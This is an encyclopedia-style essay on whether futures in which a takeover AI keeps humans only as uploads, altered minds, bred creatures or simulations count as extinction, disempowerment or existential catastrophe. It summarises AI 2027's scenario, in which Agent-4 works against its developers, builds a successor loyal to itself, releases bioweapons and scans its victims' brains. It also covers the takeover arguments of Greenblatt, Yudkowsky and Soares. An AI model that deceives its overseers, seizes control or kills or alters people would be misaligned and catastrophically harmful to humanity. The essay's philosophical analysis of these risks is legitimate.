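# Whether continuing humanity as simulated or simplified beings would count as catastrophe

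## The cases in dispute and the words used to judge them

Much of the writing on risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) asks whether a very capable system could take control of the world from people, and whether people would survive if it did. A narrower debate concerns outcomes that fit neither "everyone dies" nor "humans live on". The AI might run copies of human minds on computers, keep people alive but alter their minds, or make new creatures that resemble humans in some respects. Philosophers, forecasters and AI safety researchers variously classify such futures as human extinction, a loss of human control, a partial success, and sometimes something worse than extinction. They disagree partly about facts and values, and partly because they use the words "humanity", "death" and "extinction" to mean different things.

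### How a faint preference could produce such outcomes

The question arises because an AI that seized power might not be wholly indifferent to humans. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025) expects that a wholly indifferent AI would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. It might boil the oceans, or take the biosphere apart for energy and material. But sparing people would take so few resources that even a very weak motive could be enough. Greenblatt guesses that keeping human bodies alive would slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, which would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

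The same motive could also lead to an outcome that requires fewer resources. In Greenblatt's ranking, preserving the Earth requires the most. Keeping human bodies alive requires less, since people could live in a shelter while the planet outside became uninhabitable. Keeping people only as emulations requires the least, perhaps a trillionth of the available resources. An emulation, or upload, is a computer process that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. These figures are rough guesses from what Greenblatt calls low-effort notes, but the order of the three options is easier to believe than the numbers.

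A commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that a slight preference for having humans around would lead an AI to keep them. Someone who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents does not spend one per cent of the fruit budget on apples, but buys only peaches. Likewise, an AI that mildly liked having humans around might give them up if keeping them meant forgoing a galaxy it could have colonised. Greenblatt answered that "slight caring" here means being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, and that few humans would kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. This clarifies the term but leaves open whether AI systems would have such motives, a point on which the AI researchers Nate Soares and Paul Christiano have also differed.

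Even a motive strong enough for an AI to act on might be better satisfied by beings other than the people now alive. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), considers an AI that values symmetry and, by an unlikely accident, rates humans as fine examples of it. Such an AI could get more symmetry by cloning the most symmetrical person alive or engineering better ones, and more still by storing them in compact farms that use few resources. Farmers have treated chickens in a similar way. They wanted eggs and meat, so they bred birds that lay faster and birds with breasts so heavy they cannot walk, and housed them at the lowest cost. On this argument, free and healthy people are the best solution only for an AI that cares about their welfare in particular. The argument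 assumes that the AI pushes each preference to its limit. A less thorough AI might leave existing people more or less as it found them.

Soares, who posts as So8res, makes the same point, writing that weak preferences about humans would probably get distorted and that existing people probably would not be the optimum.

### Two illustrations

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known picture of such an outcome. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research. In the "race" ending, one of two, OpenBrain keeps using an AI system called Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against the company. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, which makes a deal with a rival Chinese AI. The two design a joint replacement, Consensus-1, which inherits the distorted values of both. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological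 weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones to kill the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival".

By 2035 datacenters and laboratories cover much of the Earth, and among them live bioengineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit all day in office-like rooms, viewing readouts of what is going on and excitedly approving of everything. They exist because their approval satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. In the scenario, Agent-4 cares roughly as little about human preferences as most people do about those of insects, so it does not keep the creatures out of kindness towards humanity. The creatures are new individuals, separate from the dead humans whose scans are stored and whom nothing in the story has yet revived.

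The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers more ground. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* lists ways in which an AI could care about people slightly and still treat them badly. It might preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to be more palatable to it, much as conservation-minded humans might edit child-killing mosquitoes out of nature. It might decide that it could not spare much matter for humans, digitize their brains and leave them in a simulated environment, where the first to master the system would become dictators until the stars died out. Other entries on the list begin more gently:

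- The AI grants every wish within a small energy budget, until someone wishes for humanity's destruction.
- It governs people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much they outgrow them.
- It lets humanity change, but steers the change towards its own odd preferences.
- It counts all life forms nearly equally as people, and so builds a paradise for nematodes.

Both works are illustrations, and neither is evidence that such outcomes are likely. The introduction to *AI 2027* presents the scenario as one of many possible futures, and Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that their uncertainty grows substantially for events after 2026. The supplement describes its list as examples, not predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares actually expect that events will never start down this path, or will take some much weirder route.

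### Six cases

The possibilities reduce to six cases, different enough that a judgement on one may not hold for the next.

- Case A, consenting uploads: people chose emulation and now live in a rich shared simulation that they govern.
- Case B, uploads without consent: an AI killed and scanned people, and it runs their emulations when and how it chooses.
- Case C, altered humans: an AI has changed the minds of living people without their consent, for example so that they approve of it.
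- Case D, bred creatures: an AI makes biological human-like beings with fewer or different capacities, none of them a person who lived before.
- Case E, new simulated people: digital beings have full human capacities but are copies of no one.
- Case F, hollow simulations: low-detail imitations act and speak like humans but may have no experience.

Two further terms, consciousness and moral status, bear on all six. A being is conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being. A being has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it or must weigh its interests. Many people think that moral status depends on consciousness, but the definitions don't require this. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, restricted the term "digital mind" to computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience,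 but allowed that a system without it might have other mental capacities that matter morally.

| Case | Continue particular people? | Living bodies? | Clearly conscious? | Full human capacities? | Control their own affairs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Consenting uploads | Disputed | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| B. Uploads without consent | Disputed | No | Disputed | Yes, unless the AI edits them | No |
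| C. Altered humans | In body, yes; after deep changes, disputed | Yes | Yes | Depends on the change | No |
| D. Bred creatures | No | Yes | Very probably | No | No |
| E. New simulated people | No | No | Disputed | Yes | Depends on the AI |
| F. Hollow simulations | No | No | No | Only in outward behaviour | No |

The creatures in the offices of *AI 2027* belong to case D. The stored brain scans in the same story are only records, and would become case B only if a machine ran them as emulations. The supplement's edited humanity is case C. The digitized brains in the supplement fall somewhere between A and B, because nobody asked for the transfer, yet the AI then leaves the inhabitants alone, and some of them end up ruling the rest.

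Case B also raises questions about life and death that don't come up in ordinary cases. Soares discusses the idea that an AI might sell stored copies of humans to aliens, and asks what to make of a person whose copies go to several buyers, or whose copy is first run in an alien zoo billions of years later, or whose mind the buyers distort before restoring it. Soares expects most routes to such a future to include a step that most people would call death.

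### Extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

Human extinction, in the plain sense, is the death of the last member of *Homo sapiens*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the word this way. By that standard, humans would be extinct in a world that contained only emulations, even if people had entered it willingly. Altered humans would still be human. The bred creatures in *AI 2027* are harder to classify, because a corgi and a wolf can interbreed and the scenario does not specify how far the creatures have diverged from their ancestors.

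In those notes, Greenblatt defines extinction differently, as every human in the universe being dead within 300 years of an AI takeover and because of it. "Dead" here includes people whom an AI has turned into someone extremely different without their informed consent, for example if "the AI rewires everyone's brain to be highly approving of it". It also includes people uploaded in a way they would not accept on reflection, but not those who consent to being uploaded. If everyone became a consenting upload, humanity would therefore be extinct under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition but not under Greenblatt's. The reverse would be true if an AI rewired every living person. Greenblatt leaves out human-like beings that do not descend in any real sense from people now living, which excludes cases D and E.

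In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) ask whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but emulations carried on. They had in mind Hans Moravec's 1988 account of people replacing themselves with digital emulations, and Robin Hanson's 2016 description of an economy in which emulations, modified and selected for valuable work, do most of the labour. They leave the question open because they suspect the answer makes little difference to most present-day safety research, though they allow that it could matter later.

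Disempowerment is the permanent loss of humanity's say over its own future, whether or not humans survive. Sienicki and Sienicki require two losses: meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course, and any realistic means of getting that influence back. Handing decisions to machines is not enough by itself, since people may keep the power to replace the machines or revise the arrangement. People can also be disempowered while living in material comfort. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes how AI could displace people from the economy by small steps, compares the people in one such future to cattle on an industrial farm, which get food and shelter from systems they neither understand nor affect. Extinction also ends humanity's say over its future, but a disempowered population may live on indefinitely. In case A, it is unsettled whether the uploads are disempowered,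 because they govern their simulation but someone else may control the computers it runs on and everything beyond them.

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines the third term, existential catastrophe, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, unrecoverable collapse or unrecoverable dystopia. Nick Bostrom (2013) defines existential risk, the danger of such a catastrophe, as a threat of "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or of the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential for desirable development.

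Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* collects Bostrom's and Ord's explanations of whom they mean by "humanity". Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life, arguing that there is no reason to suppose that the biological idea of a species tracks what people have reason to value. If humans evolved or modified themselves until they could no longer interbreed with people of today, that need not be a catastrophe in any sense. The disappearance of *Homo sapiens* therefore need not count as the end of humanity. However, Bostrom's example is of a species that changes over time or changes itself, which is quite different from a species that a machine kills and then imitates. Ord puts humans at the centre because they are the only known beings who respond to moral reasons, and would extend the word to any new kinds of moral agents that humans bring about. New simulated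 people with full human capacities could qualify on that ground, but it is less obvious whether creatures bred to approve of everything could.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, reaches a similar conclusion by correcting a simpler definition, which equates existential catastrophe with the extinction of the human species. Greaves finds two problems with it. Humanity must end eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the harm lies in ending early. And a successor with the properties that make humans special, which for Greaves are intelligence and sentience (the capacity for well-being), could replace humanity without catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Greaves then widens the definition to include outcomes about as bad as premature extinction, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. If the test is the value actually lost, however, helping somebody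 across the road could count as an existential catastrophe if it happened to lead, through a chain of events nobody could foresee, to such a tyranny a century later. Greaves calls that result only arguably strange, and tentatively suggests that it may be more natural to define the loss in terms of expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability.

The broader the definition of humanity, the harder it is to exclude the AI itself. An AI that killed everyone would arguably still be intelligent life from Earth. In that case, Bostrom's definition would count the outcome as a catastrophe only under its second half, which concerns desirable development. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli observes that writers on the subject rarely specify what they mean by "humanity" or "us". They need a definition broad enough to include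 humanity's descendants and narrow enough to exclude a dangerous AI.

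## The view that humanity would have ended

Some philosophers would define "humanity" narrowly enough to exclude emulations as well as a dangerous AI. On their view, humanity would have ended if only simulated or simplified beings remained, however pleasant their world was to live in.

The view combines the claim that the people now alive would be dead with the claim that no humanity would follow them. These claims need separate arguments. Everyone alive today will die eventually, and humanity can go on without them, so their deaths alone do not show that humanity has ended. Conversely, people might survive uploading but have no successors, leaving them as the last trace of humanity.

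Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, draws a related distinction between Going Extinct, the process in which people suffer and die, and Being Extinct, the state that follows. Some people think extinction is bad only because of the process, since nobody is left afterwards to suffer a loss. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls these equivalence views and contrasts them with further-loss views, on which the absence of later people is a second and perhaps much greater evil. The philosopher Derek Parfit held a further-loss view. He thought the difference between a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second rules out all future people. If simulated people count among those future people,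 the death of the last biological human need not bring that further loss.

### Would the people now alive be dead?

An emulation would remember a human childhood and would probably insist that it was the person who had lived it. Whether it was right would depend on what makes someone the same person over time. According to psychological accounts, a future person is you if their memories, intentions and character derive from yours in the right way, much as yours today derive from yesterday's. According to the biological account, known as animalism, whose main defenders include Eric Olson, you are a living organism and last exactly as long as it does.

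Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, argues that uploading cannot move a person into a computer, because people are made of matter. A material thing can replace all its parts gradually, as a body does through metabolism, but not all at once, and moving it requires moving some of its matter. Olson thinks sending a person to a computer as data is as impossible as sending a shoe or a dog by telegraph. A scan might leave the organism unharmed, kill it or scatter its atoms, but it would not move the organism into the computer. On this view, if an AI destroys a brain to scan it, the person dies, and any emulation is someone new with false memories of that life.

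In the version of the psychological account that Parfit defended, a person survives only if enough of the same brain continues to exist. His best-known example is a teletransporter, which destroys a traveller's body on Earth while recording the state of every cell, then has an exact copy built on Mars out of new matter. The copy has a new brain, so it is not the traveller, and an emulation would not be the original person for the same reason. However, Parfit also claimed that this would not matter, because identity is not what people have reason to care about. He thought destruction followed by replication was about as good as ordinary survival. Other psychological theorists do not require the same brain. Sydney Shoemaker, for example, held that a machine could move a person into another body by copying the states of one brain onto a blank one. An emulation could literally be the person whose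 brain the AI scanned only on a permissive account like Shoemaker's.

Parfit also argued against animalism with an example in which surgeons graft one man's head onto another man's headless body. Friends who talked to the patient afterwards would take him to be the man whose head it was. Animalism seems to imply that he is the man whose body it was and is mistaken about who he is, which many people find incredible. But the example supports the view that a person goes where the brain goes, and uploading doesn't move any part of the brain.

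The permissive account also has difficulty with copies, because a machine that can run one copy of a scan can run two. If each copy were the original person, two distinct people would both be identical to one, which is impossible. The usual repair is to say that a person survives only if they have a single continuer. Olson finds this arbitrary, since it makes a person's survival on one computer depend on whether somebody starts a second computer that has no effect on the first. The rule also implies that a scan no more harmful than an MRI would end a person's existence as soon as someone ran the result, because the person in the scanner and the emulation would both be continuers. This problem becomes practical in case B (uploads without consent), where an AI running emulations for its own purposes could run thousands of the same person at once. Under the single-continuer rule, each victim's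 survival would depend on when the AI ran the other copies.

Olson's second puzzle about copies involves two societies that have the same scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. A British society wants to make a replica to question about his work, without bringing back Wittgenstein himself, while an Austrian society wants to bring him back to life. Both would have to do exactly the same thing, so if uploading can move a person, there is no difference between resurrecting him and making a copy. The robots in *AI 2027* keep their scans for "study or revival", but on Olson's argument, nothing they did to a computer could make the result a revival rather than a copy to study.

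Some defenders of uploading reply that a person is a pattern, which can exist in two computers at once as *Moby-Dick* exists in many printed copies. Olson answers that such a pattern is abstract and cannot change or think, whereas people do both. He takes more seriously the reply that a person is made up of stages spread out in time. On that view, if one person were emulated twice, two people would have existed all along and shared their life up to the scan, as two railway lines can share a stretch of track before they divide.

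Whether an emulation's stages belong to the same person as the earlier ones may depend on whether the earlier person has reason to care about the emulation's future as their own. Olson imagines kidnappers who will scan you harmlessly, run the emulation, and then torture either you or it, whichever you choose. Even supposing himself completely selfish, he would much rather they tortured the emulation. He infers that uploading does not preserve what matters to us in survival, though he admits he is not very confident of this. The example is also weaker evidence about people whose brains an AI has destroyed, because no original remains for them to prefer. Someone might regard an emulation as worthless while they still had a body, but as much better than nothing once they had lost it. Olson replies that he knows of no philosopher who thinks that what matters in survival depends on who else exists.

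Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to escape the limits of human biology, often defend uploading by saying that identity is only a matter of patterns. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that if they are right, survival is easier to achieve, but they then have to explain why anyone should want it.

The method of uploading might also matter. Surgeons could replace a brain one small part at a time, linking each new electronic part to the remaining neurons by radio, until all the mental activity took place in the computer. This largely avoids the puzzles about copies. Some philosophers have argued that slow replacement would preserve a person and a sudden scan would not, though Olson doubts that anyone could explain why. If those philosophers are right, people in case A (consenting uploads) could choose a method that they would survive, while the victims in case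 B would have no choice.

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for their views on these and other questions, though not everyone answered every question. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

| Question | Answers | Number answering |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the brain with a digital emulation | Death 54%, survival 27%, other 19% | 1,016 |
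| Teletransporter that uses new matter | Death 40%, survival 35%, other 26% | 1,575 |
| What personal identity consists in | Psychological view 44%, biological view 19%, further fact 15%, other 32% | 1,615 |

Only about a fifth favoured the biological view, so animalism cannot explain most of the "death" answers. Some of those who favour a psychological view presumably also require the same brain for survival, as Parfit did. Others may doubt that an emulation would be conscious, in which case nobody would have survived. Either explanation fits the greater optimism about the teletransporter, which produces a living body. Parfit could have answered "death" while thinking that it hardly mattered. The survey did not cover respondents' reasons, or whether they thought a death followed by an emulation would be as bad as any other death.

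### What has to continue for humanity to continue

Even if everyone now alive would be dead, the claim that no humanity would follow them depends on what humanity is. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns begins with the obvious definition, that humanity is all living human beings taken together. By this definition, humanity would go extinct when the last *Homo sapiens* died. The definition is simple to apply, but she argues that few people really hold it. She describes three situations in which humans survive but humanity arguably doesn't.

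- In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves very few people, perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but cannot rebuild the population.
- In the Stupid Virus, an infection takes away everyone's ability to reason. Human bodies live on, without complex language, art or science.
- In Hell on Earth, everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps because of a climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government.

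The Stupid Virus comes closest to the cases in dispute. If humanity would have ended in that case, an AI could end humanity without killing anyone, by altering people's minds or breeding less capable successors. The verdict on Hell on Earth is less convincing. If humans still reasoned, remembered their history and loved their children, it would be more natural to say that humanity had survived in misery. Finneron-Burns recognises this problem when she discusses other writers, noting that flourishing might be part of what humanity is or only part of what makes it valuable. Her verdicts also rest on what she suspects most people would think, and she offers no survey to support them.

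The three situations suggest a rival definition, on which humanity consists of flourishing and certain abilities and achievements, such as reason, art, science and social connection. On this definition, humanity could continue without humans, because uploads or conscious AIs could make discoveries, feel emotions and live longer than people do. Anyone who opposes extinction only because it would prevent future achievements or happy lives would then have to explain what is wrong with replacing humans. Finneron-Burns notes that the philosopher Derek Shiller sees nothing wrong with it and recommends it.

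She expects many readers to reply that what matters is intelligence in human bodies, and culture that humans make. She says they must then explain why bodies matter. Her own explanation draws on Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. Whether humans or robots compose music may make no difference to the universe, but it can matter to humans, who feel a kinship with their own kind. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, all of which are necessary. Humanity would end in the Stupid Virus scenario because people would have lost the necessary abilities. It would also end if uploads replaced everyone, even if they could do everything that humans can, because they would not have human bodies.

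Finneron-Burns goes further and concludes that it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. Her definition does not establish this, because one could agree that a society of consenting uploads was not humanity and still think it much better than an empty planet, just as one can regret the loss of a language and be glad that its speakers' grandchildren are alive. Anyone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad needs a reason to think that only humanity, as she defines it, has value.

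The disagreement over definitions also affects what people mean when they say they oppose human extinction. Torres points out that many futurists count any successors as human, including entirely non-biological ones. One opponent of extinction may therefore want to preserve the species, while another may not care whether it survives or may want something better to replace it. Torres calls the wish for replacement a form of pro-extinctionism. Two people could sign the same warning about extinction from AI and disagree about whether it covers case A.

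### Why the human line might be worth keeping

Several philosophers have given reasons for caring about an unbroken human line, though most did not have emulations in mind. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for preventing extinction. The first is to increase the number of happy lives, and the second is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. If only the number of happy lives counted, it would make no difference whether many trillions of people lived all at once, just before extinction, or over a very long period. Frick thinks that cherishing something gives us reason to preserve it but does not commit us to making more of it. Finneron-Burns objects that individual humans die, so preserving humanity requires making more of them, just as a forest lasts only if new trees keep growing. On her reading, Frick's argument works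 only if it concerns individual humans, the trees in this analogy. But people who valued the trees without being committed to growing more could let the forest die out, and Frick told her that he did not intend this conclusion.

Frick also imagines humans who continue as separate generations, each starting from scratch and unaware of the others. The species survives, but he thinks that much of what we mean by humanity is lost. If he is right, human bodies are not enough for humanity to continue, and each generation must also inherit something from the last. An AI that killed everyone and later grew people from stored cells would break that inheritance, while consenting uploads would keep it despite having no biological bodies. The features that Frick considers special about humanity include language, moral sensitivity, art and a sense of history, none of which obviously requires a biological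 body. His argument therefore counts heavily against cases B and D (bred creatures), but much less against case A.

Samuel Scheffler argues that people now alive depend on those who will come after them. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after their death. He thinks many of their activities would seem pointless, even though the disaster would not shorten their lives. He expects much the same despair in a second scenario, in which everyone becomes infertile and humanity ends without anyone dying early. The New Statesman (2020) describes the attitude behind these reactions as a commitment to a procession of human generations in which we take our place. In an extract printed in Boston Review as *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler concludes that in one specific sense humanity's survival matters more to us than our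 own, because the prospect of humanity's disappearance does more to undermine our ability to value other things than the prospect of our own deaths.

This is partly a prediction about how people would react, which surveys could test. It also leaves open who could take the place of later generations. Someone seeking a cure for cancer would have little reason to continue if all their successors would be software, but a composer might happily carry on if the emulations would listen. Creatures bred to approve of everything would applaud any music, and hollow simulations (case F) might not hear it. Scheffler's argument therefore seems to require successors who can take up what people now value, and some emulations might do that better than some biological creatures.

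G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. If you cheerfully destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one, you treat the original as a mere container for value. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* sets out his three grounds for the bias. A thing can be valuable as the particular thing it is, it can be valuable because of a person's relationship with it, and we should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape them. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, cites Cohen and Frick for the view that this attitude is appropriate towards humanity itself.

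Cohen's bias explains why billions of happy new minds might not make up for the destruction of humanity. But it isn't absolute, and it doesn't specify how much better a replacement would have to be to justify the exchange. It is also a stronger objection to destruction than to change. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, developed it into an argument against enhancing human beings and found that argument inadequate. People who chose to upload themselves could similarly say that they were continuing what Cohen wanted to keep, but an AI that scanned and killed people could not say this on their behalf.

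Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which human beings are important or unimportant. They are important to us, and that affects what we do. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking about their abilities. An AI that asked humans to step aside because its creations were superior would be appealing to a ranking that Williams thinks does not exist. He wrote that if hostile aliens arrived, the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) takes up this line in a defence of experiments on animals.

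Nicholas Agar reaches a similar position from the debate about human enhancement. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he accepts modest improvements but argues against radical enhancement, which would raise human abilities far beyond what people can do now. He argues that some experiences and ways of living can be valuable for one species and not for another. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than ours might have no use for the friendships and pastimes that we rightly value. This counts against case A only once the uploads start to improve themselves, since an accurate emulation would begin with human values and roughly human abilities. Against uploading itself, Agar argues that while there is real doubt about whether a computer could be conscious, a person with other ways of staying alive would be irrational to take the risk.

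### Evolution and the charge of arbitrariness

One objection to this view is that *Homo sapiens* will eventually evolve into something else anyway, unless a catastrophe kills it first. Finneron-Burns herself supposes that most scholars of existential risk would not mind if humans evolved into another species of *Homo* with greater abilities. She infers that people don't care about the species as such, which is hard to reconcile with her definition's requirement of human bodies. She could relax the definition because, as she notes, biologists count any member of the genus *Homo* as human.

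A better reply is that evolution does not break the line of descent. Every child belonged to the same species as its parents, and biologists find a boundary between species only when they compare generations that lived far apart. An AI that killed everybody and then started its emulations would break the line on a particular day. But this reply makes how change happens more important than its result. If human descendants replaced their bodies part by part over thousands of years, and every generation was happy with the change, the line would be as continuous as in evolution and would lead to machines. Someone who defends embodied continuity has to accept that outcome or find a reason for valuing biological bodies that doesn't depend on gradual descent.

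The philosopher Toby Handfield also starts from the fact that the species must end. He argues that the main reasons for prolonging it are partial, because they come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. On this view, an early end can still be harmful even though some end is certain, just as murder is still wrong even though everyone dies. But Handfield expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour hastening the end, so later generations may face a painful conflict between the two kinds of reason.

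The other objection is that species membership is morally arbitrary. Peter Singer, the best-known critic of what he calls speciesism, thinks that killing a human being is usually worse than killing another animal because of mental powers such as self-awareness and rationality. He would judge each individual by its actual characteristics. A conscious emulation could have all the relevant characteristics, and ranking it below a human because it lacked a human body would resemble racism.

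Williams replies that the two attitudes have different structures. Racists and sexists rarely thought race or sex was a sufficient reason by itself. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character that served to protect the existing system. "It's a human being" works as a reason without such support. Williams admits that critics may take this as proof of how deep the prejudice goes. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) defends him against Singer and Julian Savulescu, including against the charge that he ignores how arbitrary species membership is.

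Even if Williams is right about animals, emulations are a harder case for his view. He observes that oppressed human groups come of age when they begin to speak for themselves, and that other animals never will, so humans must always act as their trustees. Emulations could speak for themselves from the first day. They could ask why they did not count as "us", and many would remember having been human.

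A forum post titled *It's OK to be biased towards humans* runs into the same problem. It argues that nobody needs a justification for putting humans first, but it uses "human" to cover certain "people-y qualities" and allows that friendly aliens might deserve concern too. Emulations of people would presumably have those qualities. One commenter wanted to give living things a preferred moral and legal status, and extended it to sufficiently detailed emulations of them. This kind of partiality gives people good reason to resist an AI that would replace them, but it does not show that the replacements would have no claims of their own.

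### The six cases

The table shows the results of applying the accounts of personal survival, and then Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity, to each case. The results for cases D, E and F are for a future in which the new beings have replaced everyone now alive.

| Case | Are the people now alive dead? | Has humanity ended? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Consenting uploads | Yes on biological and brain-based accounts; perhaps not on permissive psychological ones | Yes, because no human bodies remain |
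| B. Uploads without consent | As in case A, with more doubt if the AI runs several copies | Yes, for the same reason |
| C. Altered humans | No on biological accounts; perhaps, after deep changes, on psychological ones | Only if they have lost reason, culture or flourishing |
| D. Bred creatures | Yes | Yes, if they lack human reason and culture |
| E. New simulated people | Yes | Yes, because no human bodies remain |
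| F. Hollow simulations | Yes | Yes, on every count |

The view is most persuasive in case B, where an AI has killed everyone, broken the line of generations, and replaced a living community with copies under its control. Even someone who thought the emulations were the original people could agree that humanity, as a continuing community with its own culture, had ended.

In case A, the view can rest only on the loss of human bodies. Greenblatt would not count consenting uploads as dead, but on a biological account they have died, whether or not they consented. The arguments from Frick and Scheffler give the view little support here, because a self-governing society of uploads could remember its ancestors and carry on their projects. The remaining argument appeals to kinship with other embodied humans, but the uploads might feel that kinship too.

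Case C has the opposite difficulty. Animalism implies that people survive even if an AI rewrites their whole personality, because the organism never dies. Anyone who calls uploading death on biological grounds must therefore accept that the altered humans are alive, and object to the alteration on other grounds. Finneron-Burns can say that humanity has ended if the altered humans no longer reason or flourish. But if the AI changes only their opinion of it and leaves them clever, sociable and content, then the people are alive and humanity, by her definition, continues.

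## The view that humanity would have lost its future

Someone can accept that altered, contented people are still human and yet think that the AI that altered them caused a catastrophe. On this view, the main loss is everything humanity could have gone on to achieve, along with its power to choose what to attempt. Even if the remaining beings were conscious, happy and fully human, the outcome could be about as bad as extinction, because nobody would ever be able to reverse it.

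### Where Bostrom and Ord would place the cases

Bostrom's 2013 paper sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. The classes are defined in terms of technological maturity, the stage at which a civilization is close to the greatest productivity and control over nature it could ever achieve.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because it collapses and cannot recover.
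- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

An AI that took over would probably reach technological maturity itself, so the classification depends on whether its achievements count as humanity's. If they do, because the AI is also intelligent life from Earth, the bad versions of all six cases are flawed realizations. Bostrom's example is a rich civilization of machines, with no conscious beings to enjoy the wealth. If the AI's achievements don't count, most of the cases are extinction or permanent stagnation. Subsequent ruination would apply only if people had reached maturity before the AI took over. For example, consenting uploads might run a thriving civilization for centuries and then lose it.

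Ord sorts catastrophes by the kind of future humanity cannot escape: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilization survives in a form with "little or no value". The second, unrecoverable collapse, hardly applies here. Ord's example, in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, is a disaster that brings down civilization and ruins the environment, whereas an AI that ran emulations would have a working civilization of its own.

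According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Ord also divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one. Altered humans who approved of their AI would live in a desired dystopia, so their approval would not stop the outcome from being a catastrophe.

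Neither writer's scheme was designed for these six cases. The table applies their definitions without counting the AI itself as part of humanity.

| Case | Bostrom's classes | Ord's classes |
|---|---|---|
| A. Consenting uploads | Permanent stagnation if the AI confines them; otherwise perhaps no catastrophe | Desired dystopia if confinement costs them most of the value of their future; otherwise perhaps no catastrophe |
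| B. Uploads without consent | Extinction, or permanent stagnation if emulations continue humanity | Extinction, or an undesired or enforced dystopia |
| C. Altered humans | Permanent stagnation | Desired dystopia, if they approve |
| D. Bred creatures | Extinction | Extinction, or a desired dystopia if the creatures count as humanity |
| E. New simulated people | Extinction, unless they count as successors | Extinction, unless they count as successors |
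| F. Hollow simulations | Extinction | Extinction |

Both schemes require the loss to be permanent, or nearly so. Greaves tests this requirement with a worldwide dictatorship that people have about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing. If "potential" means the best future still possible, humanity has lost none of it, because that future is as good as it was before. Greaves rejects this result and concludes that potential should mean expected value. By that standard, people uploaded without their consent would have suffered an existential catastrophe even if they had a slim chance of escaping the AI's control.

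### A reserve for unaltered humans

The six cases combine a loss of control with changes to the beings themselves. To separate the two, suppose an AI takes the rest of the universe but leaves everyone now alive in a small reserve, without killing, scanning or altering anyone. The inhabitants have children, argue about politics and write novels, but they cannot influence anything outside and have no prospect of ever doing so. Humanity survives by Finneron-Burns's definition, because human bodies, culture and the succession of generations all continue.

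Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless condemn this outcome. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* calls it a "cosmic-scale tragedy" if people end up with a millionth of the universe or less, because people confined to a "terrarium" could have filled the stars with life. They also doubt that an AI would keep happy humans in a terrarium. *But why would the AI kill us?* compares humans with horses, which the economy no longer needs. The remaining horses exist because some people enjoy having them around, and a human reserve would similarly depend on an AI enjoying having humans around.

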